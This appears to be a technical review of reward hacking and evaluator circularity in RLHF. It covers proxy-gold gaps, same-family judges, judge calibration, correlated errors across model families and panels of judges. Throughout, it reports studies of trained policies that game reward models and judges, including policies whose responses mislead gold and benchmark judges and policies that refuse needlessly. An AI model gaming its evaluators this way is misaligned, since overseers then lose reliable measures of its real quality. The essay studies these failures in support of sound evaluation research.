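Wang and colleagues tested whether a policy exploits a reward model's weaknesses more easily when both come from the same model family. They built a policy and a set of reward models from each of three small base models, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B. They trained every reward model on preference pairs from one pool, which held equal numbers of responses from each family and was labeled by the gold models. The Qwen reward model learned faster, so they trained it on fewer pairs to match the others' accuracy of about 80 percent.

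The rent of a response is the amount by which its training score, z_p, exceeds its gold score, z_g, with both measured in standard deviations of the starting policies' scores. The growth in rent during training is the proxy-gold gap. The capture index expresses this gap as a share of the training gain:

capture index = 1 − (gain in z_g) / (gain in z_p)

If the training score rises by 2.0 and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.4. The index is 0 when the gold score rises as much as the training score, 1 when the gold score does not change, and above 1 when it falls.

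| Policy | Qwen reward model | Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Llama | 0.61 | 0.66 |

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the training score had risen 1.7 to 2.9 times as much as the gold score, so 41 to 66 percent of the training gain had no counterpart in the gold score. The gold score levelled off rather than falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. Switching the reward model's family changed the index by only 2 to 5 points, while switching the policy changed it by about 20. They attribute the policy difference to the Llama policy starting out weaker and having less real quality to gain.

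Before any selection, reward models overrated responses from their own family by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations more than reward models from other families did. Selecting the best of 256 responses barely changed this gap. The gap is an average and varied by family. After adjusting for gold score, it was 0.11 for Llama and −0.05 for OLMo, so 0.1 is not a suitable correction for other families.

Policies gained no measurable extra benefit from optimisation when the reward models came from the same family. At a KL divergence of 4, the capture index under reinforcement learning was 0.002 higher for same-family pairs, with a 95 percent interval from −0.100 to 0.101. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, or with a difference of about 0.1 in either direction.

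Wang and colleagues conclude that a reward model's capacity matters far more than whether it is related to the evaluator. By capacity they mean the amount of training data, since they did not vary model size within a family. As the number of preference pairs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 80,000, the average capture index for best-of-64 fell from 0.42 to 0.25 and then 0.17. The difference between same-family and cross-family model pairs never exceeded 2.7 points. The comparison between the two effects is convincing, but the fall may overstate the benefit of more data, because the gold models labelled the preference pairs.

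These results don't settle whether the evaluator may come from the reward model's family. The kinship comparisons changed the policy and the reward model but kept the same main evaluator. That evaluator was half Qwen and half Llama, and the reinforcement learning runs used only Qwen and Llama reward models, so there was no unrelated pairing for comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues did vary the link between reward model and evaluator, and found that the extra score from a related evaluator grew with optimisation.

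The same paper gives some reason to expect the evaluator's base model to matter. Wang and colleagues asked the trained policies about laws, novels and towns that do not exist. Policies trained with the Qwen reward model invented details in 97 to 100 percent of cases. Those trained with the Llama reward model did so in only 17 and 30 percent, but they left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. Both reward models were equally accurate on held-out pairs and had trained on data from the same pool, though the Qwen model had trained on fewer pairs. If a Qwen evaluator also favors confident detail, it could miss the invented details but still notice when a policy leaves a question unanswered, though the study did not test this.

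### When the gold score and outside judges disagree

The paper's audit experiments address the question more directly, because Wang and colleagues scored each policy with both the gold models and two Gemma 4 judges, which belong to neither the Qwen nor the Llama family. Every run trained a Qwen policy, and apart from the audits, most runs used only the Qwen reward model for training. In an audit, the gold score replaces the training reward for a response, and most conditions also penalize the policy if the response's rent is too high. Random audits select responses by chance, while targeted audits select those that the Qwen reward model scores much higher than a Llama reward model does. The two-model ensemble uses no audits and rewards each response with the lower of the Qwen and Llama scores.

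| Condition | Runs | Gold score | Judges' win rate over the starting policy | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 3 | 1.67 | 66.6% | 424 |
| 5% random audits, no fine | 3 | 1.73 | 68.0% | 423 |
| 2% random audits, heavy fine | 3 | 1.72 | 67.2% | 479 |
| 5% random audits, medium fine | 3 | 1.71 | 70.9% | 416 |
| 20% random audits, light fine | 3 | 1.90 | 71.4% | 504 |
| Targeted audits | 3 | 1.67 | 73.1% | 470 |
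| Gold score as the reward | 2 | 2.24 | 75.7% | 525 |
| Length penalty | 2 | 1.27 | 60.4% | 152 |
| Two-model ensemble | 2 | 1.78 | 61.4% | 728 |

Wang and colleagues recognise that audits make the gold score a biased evaluator, so they treat the judges' win rate as the main outcome. They do not use the table to study circularity, so the analysis below is an inference from their numbers.

When the gold score is the reward, the same models train and evaluate the policy, which is the most circular arrangement possible. Compared with training without audits, the gold score rises from 1.67 to 2.24, but the judges' win rate also rises, from 66.6 to 75.7 percent, so a circular score can accompany a real improvement. The two measures do not rise proportionally. Auditing a fifth of responses adds 0.23 to the gold score and 4.8 points to the win rate. Going from there to full gold training adds more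 to the gold score, 0.34, but slightly less to the win rate, 4.3 points. This would happen if the policy had begun to exploit the gold models' errors, but ordinary diminishing returns could produce the same pattern.

With targeted audits, the gold score stays at 1.67 while the judges' win rate rises to 73.1 percent. A team that relied on the gold score would have dismissed the best of the partial audits as useless. Circular inflation cannot explain this gap, because training used the gold score and inflation would have raised it. The gold models and the judges apparently measure somewhat different things.

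The ensemble shows the reverse. Its gold score is 0.11 higher than without audits, but its win rate is 5.2 points lower, so the two evaluators rank the policies in opposite orders. The gold models gave no reward in these runs, but they had labelled the data for both reward models. The ensemble takes the lower of the two reward models' scores, which removes errors that only one of them makes but keeps errors they share, including any from the labels. The policy may therefore have moved towards the gold models' preferences and away from the judges', which is the pattern that circularity through the labels would produce.

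Length is a competing explanation. The ensemble's responses are 72 percent longer than those from the unaudited runs, and the judges may penalize longer responses. The gold score rises only slightly with length for Qwen policies, and the slope Wang and colleagues estimate would account for roughly 0.03 of the 0.11 points. They do not report a similar slope for the judges. The policies trained with targeted audits or on the gold score won more often than the unaudited ones, but their responses were only 11 to 24 percent longer.

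The number of runs also limits what the table can support. The ensemble has only two runs, and their win rates differ a good deal, although both fall below the unaudited average. Small differences elsewhere are unreliable. For instance, targeted audits beat 5 percent random audits by 2.3 points, but the interval, from −1.0 to 5.3, includes zero. The judges can also be wrong, though Claude Haiku 5.5, checking a sample of these comparisons, agreed with them 86 to 88 percent of the time when it reached a decision. Even with more runs, the table could not separate the effect of labels from that of family, because the gold models labelled the reward models' data and also belong to the same families.

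### Keeping the outputs and changing the judge

An easier check is to rescore existing outputs with a judge from another model family. Two recent papers did this and the winner did not change, but neither result is much evidence about how relatedness affects scores.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B policies with rubrics that another Qwen model writes after seeing the policy's responses. It compares them with policies trained on other rewards, using four open-ended benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the responses, and GPT-4.1 then judged the same responses. The new method ranked first on all four benchmarks under both judges.

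The rest of the ranking was less stable. On Arena-Hard, DeepSeek gave the new method and an untrained Qwen3-32B almost the same score, 21.0 and 20.8, while GPT-4.1 gave them 19.7 and 8.9. DeepSeek scored a policy trained with fixed rubrics well below Qwen3-32B, 15.7 against 20.8, but GPT-4.1 scored it higher, 10.5 against 8.9. The two judges disagreed in these ways even though both are outside the Qwen family. The check is good evidence that the top result does not depend on a single judge, but measuring the effect of relatedness would also require a Qwen judge.

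*User as Code* (Li, 2026) compares ways for an AI agent to store facts about its user. Gemini 3 Flash answered the test questions, and a related judge, also a Gemini model, graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded all 7,700 answers again. The ranking of the systems did not change, and Cohen's kappa between the judges was at least 0.74 for every system, where zero is chance agreement and one is perfect agreement. But the competing memory systems all used the same answering model, so any extra credit the Gemini judge gave Gemini answers should have been about equal for each system and left the ranking unchanged. The study also did not train a policy against the judge, so there was no reason to expect that extra credit to grow.

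*Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) instead varied the judge used during optimisation. A language model repeatedly rewrote a prompt so that Claude Haiku 4.5 would name more of the people affected by a moral dilemma and admit more uncertainty. Haiku judged its own outputs in one run, and Grok 4.1, from a different company, judged them in the other. The optimisation changed the prompt and left the model's weights alone, but a prompt can exploit a judge's errors as a policy can.

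When Haiku wrote the answers, the prompt optimised with the Haiku judge led to 6.22 affected parties per answer by Haiku's count and 5.42 by Grok's, a gap of 0.80. With the prompt optimised with the Grok judge, the counts were 6.57 and 6.11, a gap of 0.46. Grok's higher count for the second prompt is circular evidence, because Grok was the judge during that prompt's training. Haiku's count is more persuasive, because Haiku was the training judge for the first prompt but still counted more affected parties with the second. It did so for all four language models on which Cooper and Velásquez tried the prompts.

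The judge's family may still explain little of the advantage. Each prompt came from a single optimisation run, and the run with the Grok judge lasted seven rounds instead of four. Its final prompt also specifies at least six affected parties, while the other specifies five, and this difference would raise the count under any judge.

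## Choosing and calibrating a held-out evaluator

A held-out evaluator must come from a different model family, judge the policy's responses well, and be cheap enough to run on every checkpoint the team wants to compare. Each of the five common options has a weakness.

| Evaluator | Independence | Cost | Noise | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from another family | Different base, but often the same public preference data | Lowest | Repeatable scores, unreliable on close pairs | Any response, but weaker on unfamiliar kinds |
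| Stronger LLM judge | Depends on its links to labels, rubric and policy | Moderate | Coarse scores, sensitive to the prompt | Broad |
| Panel of judges | Better if the members make different mistakes | Sum of the members | Lower than for one judge | Broad |
| Human raters | No shared model, but often the same blind spots as the labellers | Highest | High for a single vote | Broad, but weak on errors that take expertise to find |
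| Exact checks (unit tests, known answers) | Highest, if training did not use the same checks | Low once written | Little | Only tasks with checkable answers |

The model-based options differ little in accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) tested judges and reward models on 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between responses from two anonymous models. Excluding ties, a panel of LLM judges agreed with the voters 68.6 percent of the time, the best single judge (GPT-4o) 67.7 percent and the best reward model 66.6 percent. The judge's prompt could matter more than the number of judges. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, Claude 3.5 picked the correct one 68 percent of the time with one standard prompt and 59 percent with another.

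Evaluators from different developers can still make the same mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial safety judge on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and it confidently passed 30 of them. Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier, also missed 15 of those 30. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the overlap would be about three. Some of these responses may be hard for any model, but evaluators that miss the same responses cannot correct each other, even in a panel.

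Exact checks avoid this problem and are worth using even if they cover only some prompts. They miss any quality they don't test, such as whether a correct solution is readable. Only human ratings directly measure what people prefer, but few teams can afford to collect them for every checkpoint. A practical arrangement is to track training with a cheap reward model, compare the final policies with a strong judge, and check that judge against human ratings on a sample.

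### Overall agreement and agreement within a prompt

Teams often choose a judge by how closely its scores match reference labels across all questions. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg explains why this can mislead. Every model answers easy questions well and hard ones poorly, so a judge that can tell easy questions from hard ones will match the labels fairly well, even if it can't tell which of two answers to the same question is better.

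The global correlation is the ordinary correlation between judge scores S and labels O over all prompts and responses. To get the within-prompt correlation, first split each score and label into the average for its prompt x and the deviation of response i from that average:

S(x, i) = μ_S(x) + ε_S(x, i) and O(x, i) = μ_O(x) + ε_O(x, i)

The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the two deviations, ε_S and ε_O.

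In the main test, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The global correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation 0.27. Landesberg also measured recovery, which compares the average label of the judge's choices with those of random and perfect choices:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

GPT-5 was the real judge mentioned earlier, with a recovery of 21 percent. It picked the best response 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice.

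Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels. These shares imply that agreement about prompts contributes about 0.41 of the global correlation of 0.47, and agreement about responses only 0.06. A judge whose scores were random within every prompt would therefore still have a global correlation of about 0.41.

Landesberg took the labels from an earlier evaluation pipeline without explaining who or what produced them, though an appendix implies that humans did. In a further test of five judges on 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a global correlation of 0.87 with the labels, and the next best judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had 0.59. Such close agreement with human ratings would be surprising, and would be easier to explain if a related GPT model had supplied the labels.

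In a separate test with GPT-5.2 as the reference, GPT-5-mini had a global correlation of 0.84, which many teams would accept without further checks. But its within-prompt correlation was 0.54, and it recovered 52 percent of the possible gain. All three figures may be too high, because the same company makes both models and any errors they share count as agreement.

A judge with a low within-prompt correlation can still rank two policies correctly, because random errors average out over many prompts, as Landesberg acknowledges. Averaging doesn't remove errors that favour one policy, and neither correlation measures them. A direct test is to have people score a sample of responses from each policy, then calculate the judge's average error for each. If the judge overrates policy A by 0.5 points and policy B by 0.2, it overstates A's advantage by 0.3 points, however high its correlations are.

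### Benchmarks and the policies that reward models train

The tests by Frick and colleagues are part of a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. To find out which benchmark scores predict the result of RLHF, they trained nine policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and they then used DPO to train the policy to prefer the top-scoring response to another of the 16. Chatbot Arena users compared the policies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes in six days. The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. Four rated slightly below the starting model's 1178, although those differences are within the margin of error.

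Simple accuracy on pairs judged by Arena voters best predicted the policies' ratings, with a correlation that reached 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team scored each reward model by its accuracy on its weaker prompt categories instead of its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. Accuracy at picking correct answers predicted the ratings less well, and mathematics was the most useful of the five subjects. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

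These correlations are imprecise. With nine policies, the 95 percent interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the best of many metrics will look better than it is. The benchmark's human votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all come from Chatbot Arena, so the correlations may be weaker elsewhere. The experiment used one base model and DPO on a fixed set of responses, which gives a policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model than reinforcement learning does.

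Training rewards and evaluators need different tests. A reward model's ability to rank 20 existing chat models in the voters' order had almost no relation to the quality of the policy it trained, but that ability matters for an evaluator, which is used to rank policies. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a judge, agreed with only 66 percent of individual votes, yet its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.97 with the voters' ranking. That is encouraging for policy comparisons, but nobody had trained those 20 models against Gemini's scores.

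Later work has tried to make benchmarks more like the conditions in which reward models are used during training. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimised policies. They recommend pairs of responses that differ in correctness but little else, many comparisons per prompt, and responses from a variety of models. They also warn against designing a benchmark only to predict overoptimisation, because the designs that best predicted it were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance.

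### A weaker unrelated judge or a stronger related one

A team may have to choose between a strong judge that is linked to the training signal and a weaker judge that is not. The argument for the weaker judge is that using more evaluation prompts reduces the noise in its scores, but would not reduce the bias from a link to the training signal.

Suppose the unrelated judge's error in comparing the two policies on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 3 points and averages zero. The related judge's error has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, but the judge overstates policy A's advantage by 0.1. With n prompts, the expected squared errors in the measured difference are

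unrelated judge: 9/n

related judge: 2.25/n + 0.01

The stronger judge is more accurate on average up to n = 675 prompts, where the two are equal. With more prompts, the unrelated judge is more accurate on average.

The argument for the related judge is that a weak judge's errors are rarely entirely random. A weak judge may miss false claims that a stronger judge would catch, and it may overrate long, confident answers. Many reward models make the same mistakes, so the judge with no known link to training may share more errors with the reward model than the related one does. The effect of a family link can also be modest. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, sharing a pretraining run with the reward model raised the measured gain by 10 to 25 percent, and a weak judge's own biases could easily have a larger effect.

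The choice between a stronger related judge and a weaker independent one should depend on the comparison. If both policies start from the same model and train against the same reward model for a similar time, much of the related judge's bias cancels, and the stronger judge is probably better. If the team is choosing which of two reward models to train on and the judge is related to one of them, the bias does not cancel, so independence matters more. A team that can run both judges can ask people about a sample of the pairs on which the judges disagree.

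### One scale for all scores

To compare gains between evaluators, a team needs a fixed reference set, such as several responses from the starting policy to each test prompt. Each evaluator scores this set once, which gives a mean m and a standard deviation s. Every later score then becomes

z = (score − m) / s

For example, the training reward model's scores might average 2.0 on the reference set, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 5.0 for the trained policy. The held-out judge's scores might average 61 on the reference set, with a standard deviation of 8, and 69 for the trained policy. The policy's gain is then 2.0 standard deviations on the training reward model and 1.0 on the held-out judge. The team must keep the reference mean m and standard deviation s fixed for all checkpoints, because recomputing them for each policy would set every policy's average to zero.

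The standard deviation should come from differences between responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, this within-prompt standard deviation was 51 percent of the overall one for the judge and 44 percent for the labels. Dividing by the overall standard deviation would therefore roughly halve every gain, and the exact reduction would differ between evaluators.

Noise also inflates s, which makes gains look smaller on a noisier evaluator. To avoid this, the team can express each gain as a share of the score gap between the starting policy and a second reference policy, which should be clearly better and not trained against either evaluator. If the judge gives the better reference policy 71, the gain from 61 to 69 is 0.8 of the gap. This works only if both evaluators' scores reflect the same improvement between the reference policies.

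Rescaling a judge's scores makes their units comparable but does not improve the judge's choices. When Landesberg fitted judges' scores to the labels with a non-decreasing curve, the global correlation improved by about 23 percent on average. Recovery barely changed, because such a curve keeps the responses in the same order, apart from ties.

### Order, length and format

LLM judges that compare two responses may favour the one they read first or the one they read second. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose policy A's true chance of winning is 73 percent (a log-odds of 1), and being read first adds 1 to a response's log-odds of winning. A then wins 88 percent of comparisons when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. The average, 69 percent, is much closer to the truth than either figure but slightly too low. Averaging the log-odds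 instead recovers 73 percent, provided the margin is the same on every prompt. Randomising the order takes half as many judgements and removes the same bias on average, but the result is noisier and doesn't show how often the judge changes its choice when the order changes.

Length and formatting are harder to control because they can be part of quality. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a response to one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five open reward models agreed with people on 33 percent of these pairs on average, and one agreed on only 20 percent. Selecting pairs this way probably exaggerates the problem, since it also picks out careless votes for short answers. Still, training a policy on the worst of these models would strongly encourage longer responses.

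One way to adjust for this is to fit a regression to the judge's choices:

log-odds(A preferred) = a + b · (difference in length) + c · (difference in formatting)

The intercept a estimates how strongly the judge would prefer policy A if the responses had equal length and formatting. This estimate is reliable only if the data contain pairs that are nearly equal in both. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers nearly tripled in length, so the estimate would mostly be extrapolation. The adjustment can also remove real improvement, for example when a longer answer includes a warning the shorter one omits. Reporting both the raw and the adjusted result lets readers see how much of the result depends on length.

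### Agreement with people on the trained policy's responses

A judge's agreement with people depends on which responses they both assess. Landesberg's main test left out a policy instructed to give bad answers. Including it raised GPT-5's global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21 to 67 percent, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the ordinary responses apart.

The team should test the judge on responses from the trained policies it will compare, because training may have pushed them towards errors that are rare in ordinary data. People should label pairs of responses from the starting policy and from the trained policy, without knowing which policy wrote them. If the judge agrees with these labels on 80 percent of the starting policy's pairs but only 65 percent of the trained policy's, the higher figure does not apply to the trained policy. The team also needs to measure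 how often people agree with each other, because matching individual raters 70 percent of the time is a good result if the raters agree with each other only slightly more often.

Lee and colleagues included a check of this kind in their procedure for validating safety judges. Two annotators label 200 responses from the last 50 training steps, including some that the judge passed with high confidence. The procedure also repeats the checks on existing labelled data whenever the judge's supplier releases a new version. Rescoring 4,324 items cost them 14 cents, and the two versions of the judge agreed on at least 98 percent of the items in each dataset. A team that uses a commercial judge over several months could do the same with its reference set.

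### A worked case: one judge for multimodal policies

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They used simple rules to compute the training reward and reserved a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to judge the results. The judge therefore belongs to the same model family as the policies, but the reward did not come from that family.

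Training and evaluation also shared data from another Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B, which marked each question as harmless, ambiguous or risky and wrote a reference answer. The simplest reward used the risk label, and a second reward also gave credit for words that appeared in the reference answer. The final judge saw the label and the reference answer, so a mistake in either could affect both training and evaluation.

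With the simplest reward, the smallest policy's training score rose while the judge's rating fell by 0.98 points on a 10-point scale. The judge classed 42.6 percent of that policy's responses as reward hacking, mostly because they refused needlessly or gave a stock reply. The links do not undermine this result. The starting policy is also a Qwen model, so any fixed premium the judge gives Qwen models cancels out of the change in rating, and shared labels would be more likely to hide the decline than to create it.

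The second reward cut the hacking rate to 25.5 percent, and the rating now rose by 0.21 points. This improvement is probably real, since the reward no longer favoured refusing ambiguous questions. Its size is less certain, because the policy learned to use the reference answer's words and the judge compared the policy's responses with that same answer.

The judge also always read the starting policy's response first, with labels that identified the baseline and the trained model. Any resulting bias should largely cancel when two trained policies are compared, but it could account for a gain as small as 0.21 over the starting policy. Yao and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings, and they acknowledge that their hacking rates may reflect the judge's biases.

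A smaller experiment on charts was more circular. Qwen3-VL-235B supplied part of the reward by checking whether a response matched the image, even though an appendix describes the judge as never used in training. The hacking rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent when the team added this reward. If the same model also measured that rate, as the paper's general procedure implies, the drop is weak evidence that hacking really declined.

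Liu and colleagues used a more independent judge for a similar question. They edited a Mistral reward model to reduce its preference for features such as length and flattery, trained Qwen and Llama policies on the original and edited versions, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the responses. The judge has a different base model from both the policies and the reward model, though the paper does not name the source of the reward model's preference labels.

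For the Qwen policy, the judge found unnecessary verbosity in 74 percent of responses after training on the original reward model and 58 percent after training on the edited one. Average length, which can be measured without a judge, fell from 331 to 285 words. The increase in quality ratings, from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10, is weaker evidence. The ratings come from 100 prompts, the Llama policy showed no such gain, and the team reports no check against human ratings. The judge was also instructed not to reward length, formatting or flattery, which are among the features the edit was designed to discourage.

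## Checking whether the held-out evaluator has been fooled too

Choosing a judge from another model family removes a known link to training, but the judge may still overrate the same responses as the training reward model. If the policy exploits an error that both models make, both scores rise, and a team that only checks whether the scores diverge will miss the problem.

### Shared errors across model families

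Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One leaderboard covered 71 models, and each of its questions had three wrong options. When two models on that leaderboard both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

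Accuracy can affect how often two models agree more than family does. On that leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 2 points to a pair's agreement rate, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. On the other leaderboard, which covered 349 open models, sharing a developer added 7 points and sharing a base architecture added 8, while higher accuracy added only 5. Changing family therefore helps, but if the training judge is already strong, replacing the evaluator with the strongest model from another company may add less independence than the team expects.

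Shared errors also distort comparisons between policies of different ability. Kim and colleagues used each company's most accurate model to grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. Each grader credited wrong answers that matched its own mistakes and marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

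Models used as a panel of judges show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The three most correlated pairs of models each combined two families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between same-family and different-family correlations was larger, at 0.11, when the models chose the better of two responses, which is closer to a policy comparison.

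These tests used ordinary questions, not the output of a policy trained to score well with a judge. Wang describes an experiment by Zhou (2026) that did use such policies. Qwen3 policies trained by self-play on GSM8K raised their judge's pass rate while their accuracy stayed flat. The errors also transferred to judges from other model families. Wang reports the same pattern with separate, frozen judges.

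### Training and gold scores that rise together

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies that fooled both the gold judge and a public benchmark. The gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before giving a score from 0 to 9. They chose it from outside the Qwen family to avoid bias, because they used its scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained some of these judges to give a score immediately. They trained others first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), then to predict its scores through reinforcement learning.

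These judges supplied the reward for three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

With judges that scored immediately, the results resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most policies reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, while the gold score peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall. Liu and colleagues tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the largest judge, and none of them prevented the fall.

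With distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training score again approached its maximum, but the gold score also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's responses and found bad responses that misled the judge into scoring them highly. All of the more than 100 examples they inspected used the same strategy. The gold judge's instructions already told it to give very low marks to responses written to win a high score, and rewriting the instructions to target this strategy did not help.

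Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict which training judges would produce this result. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
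| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rises |

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential, and suggest that supervising a judge's reasoning may work better than supervising only its verdicts. But a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also acquire its weaknesses. If so, a policy that learns to fool the copy could also fool the gold judge. Shared weaknesses would also fit the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, where the gold judge answered immediately and usually preferred policies trained by judges that did the same. However, policies trained with a distilled 1.7-billion-parameter judge still lost gold score, so imitating the gold judge's reasoning was not always enough.

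Inherited weaknesses also can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama policy misled a judge that had supplied none of the training data. That judge, GPT-4.1, compared the policy's responses with a baseline model's on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy has only 8 billion parameters, but it scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. It scored 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts. All these scores are adjusted for style, such as length and formatting. Without the adjustment, the second policy scored 99.2 and 97.2 percent, so the adjustment removed some of the inflation, but the policy still ranked second only to o3 in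 both categories.

The policies built on the two Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so the benchmark result shows that the responses could mislead a second judge with a different task and prompts, but not that they would mislead one from another company. Gemini 2.5 is also a standard judge for Arena-Hard, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are more reproducible.

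### How much a panel of judges adds

How much a panel helps depends on how similar its members' mistakes are. Suppose each of J judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors of two judges on the panel have an average correlation of r. (Here r describes two judges on a panel, not the evaluator and the training reward model.) The average of their scores then has an error variance of

σ² · (1 + (J − 1)r) / J

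Independent judges would reach the same precision with a panel of size

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

Afrin and Shihab measured this number for a panel of four reward models from three families. It was 1.56 when the panel scored responses from one small language model and 1.49 for another. An effective number of 1.5 means 1 + 3r = 4/1.5, so r is about 0.56. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so adding more such judges could never make the panel equivalent to more than 1.8 independent ones.

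Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Asking them to reason first raised the correlation and lowered the effective number to 1.9. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong 9 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people were often divided too. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

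The effective number measures how much averaging reduces noise, but averaging does less to reduce circularity. In the Gaussian model, the inflation of a measured gain depends on the covariance between the evaluator's error and the training reward model's error. When a panel averages its members' scores, this covariance is the average of the members' covariances, so the panel's inflation is also the average of theirs.

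In the earlier best-of-16 example, the true gain is 1.25, but a judge whose error has a correlation of 0.6 with the training reward model's error measures a gain of 2.00. A panel of nine such judges also measures 2.00, with less noise. Replacing half of an even-sized panel with judges whose errors are unrelated to training would lower the measured gain to about 1.63.

A policy can also learn to exploit a whole panel when the panel supplies the reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K. The reward was an evaluator's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent. When training continued far beyond that, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

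They then averaged the judgements of four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy found forms of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong. This is weaker evidence about a held-out panel, because the policy trained directly against all four evaluators, but it does show that the four shared enough errors for one policy to exploit.

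Panels still have some value. In Afrin and Shihab's own GSM8K test, averaging five judges to choose among 32 candidates yielded a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge did on average. It also overstated the chosen answer's quality less. More complicated ways of weighting the judges did not reliably yield better answers than the plain average. The test was hard for any panel because the model that wrote the candidates solved only 3 percent of the problems.

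### Why agreement between judges cannot rule out a shared error

Afrin and Shihab's proof that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share takes only a few steps. Leaving out constant offsets, write judge j's score for a response as

s_j = q + e_j

where q is the response's quality and e_j is the judge's error. Now take any quantity h that varies between responses to the same prompt and averages zero. Suppose the true quality is actually q + h, and every judge's error is actually e_j − h. The score is then

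(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j

which is the same as before. The two cases produce identical scores, so no statistic calculated from those scores can distinguish them.

Suppose every judge gives one response 8 and another 6. Those scores may be accurate, but the true qualities may also be 6 and 8, with every judge overrating the first response by two points and underrating the second by two. In that case, the judges unanimously choose the worse response.

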